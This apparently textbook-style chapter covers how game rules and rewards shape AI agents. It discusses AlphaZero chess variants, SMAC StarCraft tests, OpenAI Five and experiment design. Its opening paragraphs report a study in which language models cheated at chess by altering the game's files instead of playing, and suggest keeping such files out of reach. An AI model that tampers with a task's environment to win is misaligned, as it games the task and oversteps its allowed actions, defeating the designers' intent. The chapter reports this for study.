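Language models can also find ways to win that a designer did not intend. In 2025, Palisade Research told several models to win against a strong chess program. Some altered the game's files instead of trying to win by playing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. These are old models, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones would cheat.

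A penalty would be a poor way to stop a model from cheating at chess by tampering with the game's files. No cheating is acceptable in a chess match, and a model that expected to lose might still gain from cheating despite the penalty. Organisers can instead keep the files out of the model's reach, which prevents this kind of cheating however much the model would gain from it.

### Recognising a badly set penalty

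GT Sophy and OpenAI Five suggest several warning signs:

- The agent keeps incurring the penalty while its total reward rises. The price is probably too low, or the definition misses some of the behaviour it should cover.
- The agent also gives up legitimate actions that carry a small risk of the penalty. Designers of a racing agent should count attempted passes as well as collisions, because an agent that never passes may have a perfect safety record.
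- The agent behaves well against copies of itself but badly against people. Its training opponents probably don't create the situations in which the penalty matters.
- The shaped reward rises but the agent doesn't win more often. It may be collecting rewards that no longer help it win.

A hard rule is better than a penalty when an action is never acceptable and the designer can define it exactly. The rule also still applies after training. A penalty affects only what the agent learns, so a trained agent may still take the forbidden action during a match in an unfamiliar situation.

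Adjusting rewards or penalties suits actions that are sometimes acceptable, such as contact between racing cars. The designer may need people to judge the results, because a formula can't fully capture what people consider fair. Sony AI saved thousands of policies during its experiments, narrowed them down with automated tests, and had a committee and test drivers help choose which ones to race.

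A designer has little reason to penalise a behaviour that only looks wrong until they know that it makes the team lose games. For example, agents that group five heroes in one lane may have a bad habit that they will drop as they improve, or they may have found a good strategy that people rarely use.

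## Changing one rule to measure its effect

OpenAI never compared agents trained with one courier and with five, so nobody knows how much that rule shaped their play. To find out, a designer has to change one rule and keep everything else the same. The designer can then train new agents under the changed rule to see what the original rule encourages. In the commons game, for example, agents that learned without the beam overharvested. The designer can also put a frozen agent, whose policy no longer changes, into the altered game to see how far its policy relies on the old rule.

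The two tests can give very different answers. Suppose the frozen agent in grid soccer is a defender that has learned to block.

| Change to grid soccer | The frozen agent | Newly trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| The goals swap places | Attacks and defends the wrong ends | Learn the old strategy in mirror image |
| A player who bumps into another keeps the ball | Goes on blocking, though it gains less | Have less reason to block |
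| Players may also move two squares | Never uses the new move | May learn a faster attack |

Swapping the goals makes the frozen agent play badly, even though good strategy stays the same. Allowing the two-square move could change the game greatly, but the frozen agent would play as it did before.

### Nine changes to the rules of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues made nine small changes to the rules of chess and trained a new AlphaZero agent for each, plus one for ordinary chess. They did not change the board, the pieces or the starting position.

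AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search then explores possible continuations, visiting promising moves more often, and AlphaZero plays the move the search visited most. All ten agents started from random networks and learned by self-play for a million training steps with identical settings.

Each trained agent then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. Without added randomness, it would have played nearly the same game every time, so the researchers chose the first ten moves on each side at random, giving more weight to moves the search ranked higher.

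| Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Plausible openings, in trillions | Value of a bishop, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chess) | 51.8% | 50.8% | 2.58 | 3.33 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| No castling for the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Pawns move only one square | 51.6% | 50.3% | 82,400 | 3.14 |
| Pawns can also move two squares from the row after their starting row (semi-torpedo) | 53.6% | 50.9% | 54.5 | 2.95 |
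| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere (torpedo) | 56.8% | 54.0% | 1.30 | 2.46 |
| Pawns can step backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% | 107 | 2.85 |
| Pawns can step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 685 | 1.98 |
| Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 1.36 | 3.22 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 3.97 | 3.13 |

White's score counts a win as one and a draw as half, so 50% means moving first brings no advantage. White scored above 50% in every version.

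Four of the versions differ only in where pawns can move two squares: nowhere, from the starting row, from two rows, or from anywhere. With one second per move, White scores 51.6%, 51.8%, 53.6% and 56.8% respectively, and the order is the same with one minute per move. This steady rise across four settings is better evidence that the rule has an effect than a difference between two settings would be.

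To estimate the variety of openings, Tomašev and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how widely the network spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s}) \log p(\mathbf{s}),$$

where $p(\mathbf{s})$ is the probability that the network gives to a sequence $\mathbf{s}$ of ten moves by each side. The number $e^H$ is how many equally likely openings would have the same entropy. For ordinary chess, $H$ is 28.58, which gives 2.58 trillion openings, or about 4.2 equally good choices each turn. Limiting pawns to one square raises this to about seven choices, though players have fewer legal moves. The slower game punishes an imprecise opening less.

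For the value of the pieces, they fitted a formula that predicts a game's result from the difference in the number of each piece:

$$g = \tanh(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q).$$

Here $d_P$ is how many more pawns one side has than the other, and the remaining $d$ terms are the same differences for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights $w$ measure how much each piece matters. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. For ordinary chess, the knight, bishop, rook and queen were worth 3.05, 3.33, 5.63 and 9.5, close to the traditional 3, 3, 5 and 9.

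When chess pawns could step sideways, a rook's value fell from 5.63 pawns to 2.99 and a bishop's from 3.33 to 1.98. Rooks and bishops moved as before, so their values probably fell because pawns became stronger. This fits AlphaZero's play, in which it often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, normally a bad trade.

### Chess without castling

Castling lets a player move the king two squares towards a rook and put the rook on the king's other side in one turn. It takes the king to safety and brings the rook into play. Tomašev and colleagues thought that banning it might make players attack more, because kings stay exposed, or less, because their own king would be open to a counter-attack.

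The ban led to fewer draws. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiment, puts the probability that the ban reduces draws at 99.9% or more at one second a move, and at least 87% at one minute. The same holds for the torpedo and semi-torpedo variants, and for counting stalemate as a win.

White's score rose by 1.5 points at one second a move, but by only 0.5 points at one minute a move. With 1,000 games per version, the 0.5-point rise could easily be due to chance. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, had expected White's advantage to be somewhat larger, and he thought the results confirmed this.

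Removing castling cuts the overall number of plausible opening continuations by more than half, but the effect depends on White's first move. If White advances the king's pawn two squares, one of the most common first moves, the number rises fortyfold, from 20 billion to 810 billion. AlphaZero's favourite defence to this move in ordinary chess is the Berlin, in which White's main reply is to castle, so that line disappears without castling. If White instead starts by bringing out the king's knight, the number falls from 6.75 trillion to 2.16 trillion.

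AlphaZero learned to bring the king to safety with ordinary moves. In one of its main lines, White's king moves sideways on move 8 and reaches a sheltered square on move 18. Kramnik noticed that such games were sharper, with both sides attacking each other's kings at the same time.

When castling was banned for only the first ten moves, AlphaZero chose slow openings and castled once the ban ended. White scored lower than in ordinary chess, and according to chess24's *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, the games were much less decisive. A designer who tested only the ten-move ban would have got the direction of the full ban's effect wrong.

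People may respond to a rule change differently from AIs. In January 2020, grandmasters played a no-castling tournament in Chennai, and 89% of the games were decisive. They were playing blitz, a fast form of chess, and had no established openings to rely on. We don't know how much the rule contributed to the result, because nobody compared these games with ordinary blitz between the same players.

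### What one agent per variant leaves open

Tomašev and colleagues assumed that each agent had learned its own version of chess about equally well, but didn't test this. An agent that had learned its version less well would make more mistakes, which lead to decisive games, so a lower draw rate could come from the rule change or from weaker play.

Every version produced more draws at one minute a move than at one second. The researchers suggest that the versions with fewer draws may be harder to play because they take more calculation. White's score also moved closer to 50% with more time. Under torpedo rules it was still 54.0%, so that advantage is less likely to be a side effect of hurried play.

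Training has random elements too, so a second agent trained under the same rules might play differently. The 99.9% accounts only for chance in individual games, not in training. Changes in piece values could also come from this randomness. A rook's value fell from 5.63 pawns to 5.02 without castling, which makes sense because castling helps rooks into play. But it fell further, to 4.76, when stalemate counted as a win, which has no obvious connection with rooks. Without a second agent trained on ordinary chess, it is hard to know how large a change must be before it can be attributed to the rules rather than to chance in training.

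The study also includes something close to a frozen-agent test. The researchers checked how likely the network trained on ordinary chess was to choose openings preferred by a no-castling agent. By their measure, it gave a typical opening about 1/500,000 of the probability that the no-castling network did. For openings preferred by the agent trained with stalemate as a win, the fraction was about 1/12. That rule hardly matters in the opening, so 1/12 may be roughly how much two agents differ by chance. The far larger gap for castling suggests that a player of ordinary chess would have a lot to relearn.

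### Winning StarCraft battles without seeing the enemy

An agent can also depend on conditions that its designers didn't think of as rules. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small StarCraft II battles into a test of cooperation called SMAC. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, and the agents together fight an army run by the game's built-in AI. SMAC has 14 scenarios, and within a few years the best methods were winning nearly every battle in most of them.

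Each scenario always used the same units in the same starting positions. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspected that agents could win by repeating a fixed series of actions. To check, they trained agents that could not see allies or enemies and knew only their own identity, the number of steps since the battle began, and which actions were available.

Using a standard training method called MAPPO, they compared these agents with ones that had normal observations:

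- In four scenarios, the agents that couldn't see won as often as those that could.
- When eight units faced nine, or 27 faced 30, they did much worse but still won often.
- In a scenario where six units have to hold a corridor against 24, they learned nothing useful.

Ellis and colleagues tried a second method, QMIX, on the scenarios that MAPPO hadn't completely solved. At least one of the two methods produced a good policy without sight in 10 of the 14 scenarios.

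The agents still got some information about where enemies were from the list of available actions, which included an attack only when an enemy was in range. Even so, a test of teamwork under limited vision should not be winnable with so little information.

Ellis and colleagues trained new agents without sight, so their results show what the SMAC scenarios require. Ordinary SMAC agents, which can see, may still have learned to watch their opponents even where they didn't need to.

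In a related experiment, researchers trained a network to predict the future reward estimated by agents that had trained normally with QMIX, but hid all information about the units from the network. Its typical error was only 5 to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle. But if every battle unfolds in much the same way, the elapsed time alone will predict the estimates, even if the agents were using information about the units. A more direct test would be to change the starting positions and run the same agents without further training.

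SMACv2, the revised version, draws each team's units at random, varies where they start, and replaces the single sight and attack ranges shared by all units with each unit type's real ranges, subject to a minimum attack range. Agents therefore cannot know in advance which unit they will control or where it will be. When Ellis and colleagues again trained agents without sight, this time using MAPPO, none learned a good policy in any scenario.

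SMACv2 was harder for ordinary agents too. They won very few battles when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. Because part of the drop in win rate from SMAC to SMACv2 comes from harder battles, the drop doesn't measure how much agents had relied on fixed starts.

### Making a familiar game easier

One way to handle the problem of difficulty is to make the altered game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents trained on Atari video games, without training them further, on versions that are simpler or differ only in something irrelevant, such as colour. The researchers ran 30 episodes of each version and averaged the results over three random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a run. They also had people play some of the altered games.

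An agent that understood the game should score at least as well on an easier version. If its score falls, added difficulty can't be the reason, so the agent must have relied on something the change removed. The paper's title gives the researchers' verdict on the agents. Atari games mostly involve a single learner, so the method applies to competitive games better than the verdict does. In a competitive game, a change that makes the game easier for an agent may also make it easier for its opponent.

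Language models need a different kind of test because they have already learned how things usually work from their training text. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) has 20 new text games whose hidden rules can contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. The agent receives its goal and the available actions, and has to discover the rules over five or ten episodes.

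Ten of the games repeat exactly, so an agent can succeed by doing whatever worked last time, much like the StarCraft agents that couldn't see. The other ten change the visible situation but keep the underlying rule. An agent that improves only in the repeated games has probably memorised a solution.

A language model can also adjust between episodes without any change to its network, so a single average score would combine its first-episode performance with its later improvement. The first-episode score mostly reflects the model's initial expectations, while the improvement afterwards shows how well it discards them.

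### New opponents under the same rules

A test can also keep the rules fixed and vary the opponents. OpenAI did this after the match against OG in a public event called the Arena, where OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams from 18 to 21 April 2019 and won 99.4% of the games.

Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win for OpenAI Five if the human team abandoned it. Some teams left as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes, and a few probably had technical problems. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so counting them makes little difference to the win rate.

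The 29 teams that beat the system won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Any repeat winner may have found a weakness in the system, or may just have been very good.

A win rate is an average over the opponents an agent happened to face, so an agent can have a high one and still lose every game to someone who has worked out how to beat it. One of Littman's soccer agents, for instance, usually beat a hand-written player but never beat the challenger trained against it. Four days of public play is a useful way to look for such weaknesses, but training a challenger against the frozen agent would be more thorough.

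The Arena provides little evidence of how much OpenAI Five depended on its rules, because the rules never changed. An agent that would have played badly with different couriers could have had the same record as one that would still have played well.

### Planning a controlled rule change

A designer can combine retraining and frozen-agent tests in one experiment, for example to find out whether the collision rule in grid soccer causes defenders to block.

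The designer should first write down the expected change in behaviour, for example that defenders will spend fewer turns in the attacker's path. Without a written prediction, almost any result can seem to make sense afterwards. Either of Tomašev and colleagues' two accounts of castling would have sounded convincing once the results were in. A wrong prediction can also teach the designer something. Kramnik expected more decisive games if stalemate counted as a win, and was surprised by how little changed. He concluded that players can usually defend the same endings in other ways.

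The next step is to test one setting at several values. The chance of losing the ball in a collision could be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero. Effects don't always grow in proportion to the setting, so testing only the two extremes could wrongly suggest that a halfway value has half the effect. Ellis and colleagues built a version of SMACv2 in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, while each teammate has a set chance of being able to see that enemy at all. When that chance was 100%, agents came close to solving some scenarios. At 50%, they did about as badly as at zero.

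The same experiment shows that a rule's effect can depend on the other rules. The agents' results at 100% and zero hardly differed until the researchers removed the list of attacks available to the agents. A designer who finds no effect should check whether something else in the game makes up for the change.

Changing one rule sometimes requires changing another. When Tomašev and colleagues let pawns move backwards or sideways, they also had to adjust the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without progress, because otherwise a game might never end. In such cases, a third group of agents should train with only the second change.

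Each setting needs several agents, trained from different random seeds. With $k$ agents that each play $n$ games, the standard error of the average win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{kn}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{agent}}$ is how much agents trained in the same way differ, and $\sigma_{\text{game}}$ is how much single results vary. Suppose these are 5 and 50 percentage points. One agent that plays 10,000 games gives an error of about 5 points. Five agents that play 1,000 games each give an error of 2.3, with half as many games. More games can't make up for having only one agent.

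Finally, the designer should measure behaviour as well as wins. In self-play between identical agents, each side wins about half the time under any fair rules, so a rule change can alter the style of play without changing the win rate. In soccer, the designer would count blocks, steals and the length of each attack.

Counting how often agents use a new rule isn't enough to measure its effect either. When stalemate counted as a win, it ended 37.2% of AlphaZero's decisive games at one second a move. Yet AlphaZero drew only 2.4% fewer games than in ordinary chess, and only 0.8% fewer at one minute a move. It had no reason to prefer checkmate where stalemate would also win, so many of the games that ended in stalemate would have been wins under the ordinary rules.

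### Separating reliance from difficulty

A rule change may make the game harder or easier, so a frozen agent's lower score may not mean that it relied on the old rule. Testing agents trained under each set of rules on both versions of the game helps to distinguish reliance on the old rule from a change in difficulty.

Take a game with a fixed opponent, such as the StarCraft battles. Let $U_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}})$ be the win rate under the new rules of an agent trained under the old ones, and define the other combinations in the same way. The frozen agent's loss then splits into two parts:

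$$U_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - U_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{U_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - U_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{U_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - U_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{reliance}}$$

Suppose the old agent wins 90% of battles under the old rules and 40% under the new ones, while a retrained agent wins 75% under the new rules. Of the old agent's 50-percentage-point drop, 15 points come from the game being harder and 35 from the agent's reliance on the old rules. This split assumes that the retrained agent has learned the new rules as well as it can. If more practice would have raised its win rate to 85%, the true figures would be 5 and 45.

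When agents compete with each other, the old and new agents can play head to head. These results are invented:

| Rules in the match | Old agent wins | New agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 30% |
| New | 40% | 60% |

Each agent does better under the rules it trained with, so both have adapted to their own game. If the new agent won 60% under both sets of rules, it might simply be the stronger player. We can't distinguish these cases by comparing the agents under only one set of rules.

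### What the tests cost

Retraining is practical in chess, where AlphaZero can replace decades of human experimentation in hours. In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues needed two months to train Rerun, their second agent, from scratch. They estimated that starting over after each of their roughly twenty major changes would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. Testing a single rule at six values with three seeds each would take 18 runs the size of Rerun, or about three and a half times the computation used for OpenAI Five.

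Shorter runs use less compute. Berner and colleagues tested several training settings in runs of about a week, at an eighth of Rerun's scale. But such runs show only how a change affects agents early in training. Designers can also continue training a copy of an experienced agent under the new rule, though habits learned under the old rule may persist and hide some of the new rule's effect.

A frozen-agent test requires matches but no training. A designer unsure about twenty rules could change each in turn, see which changes most disrupt the agent's play, and retrain only for those. This works for rules the agent already relies on, but not for a new option such as the two-square pawn move, because a frozen agent may never try it. Finding out what a new option encourages requires training agents that can use it.
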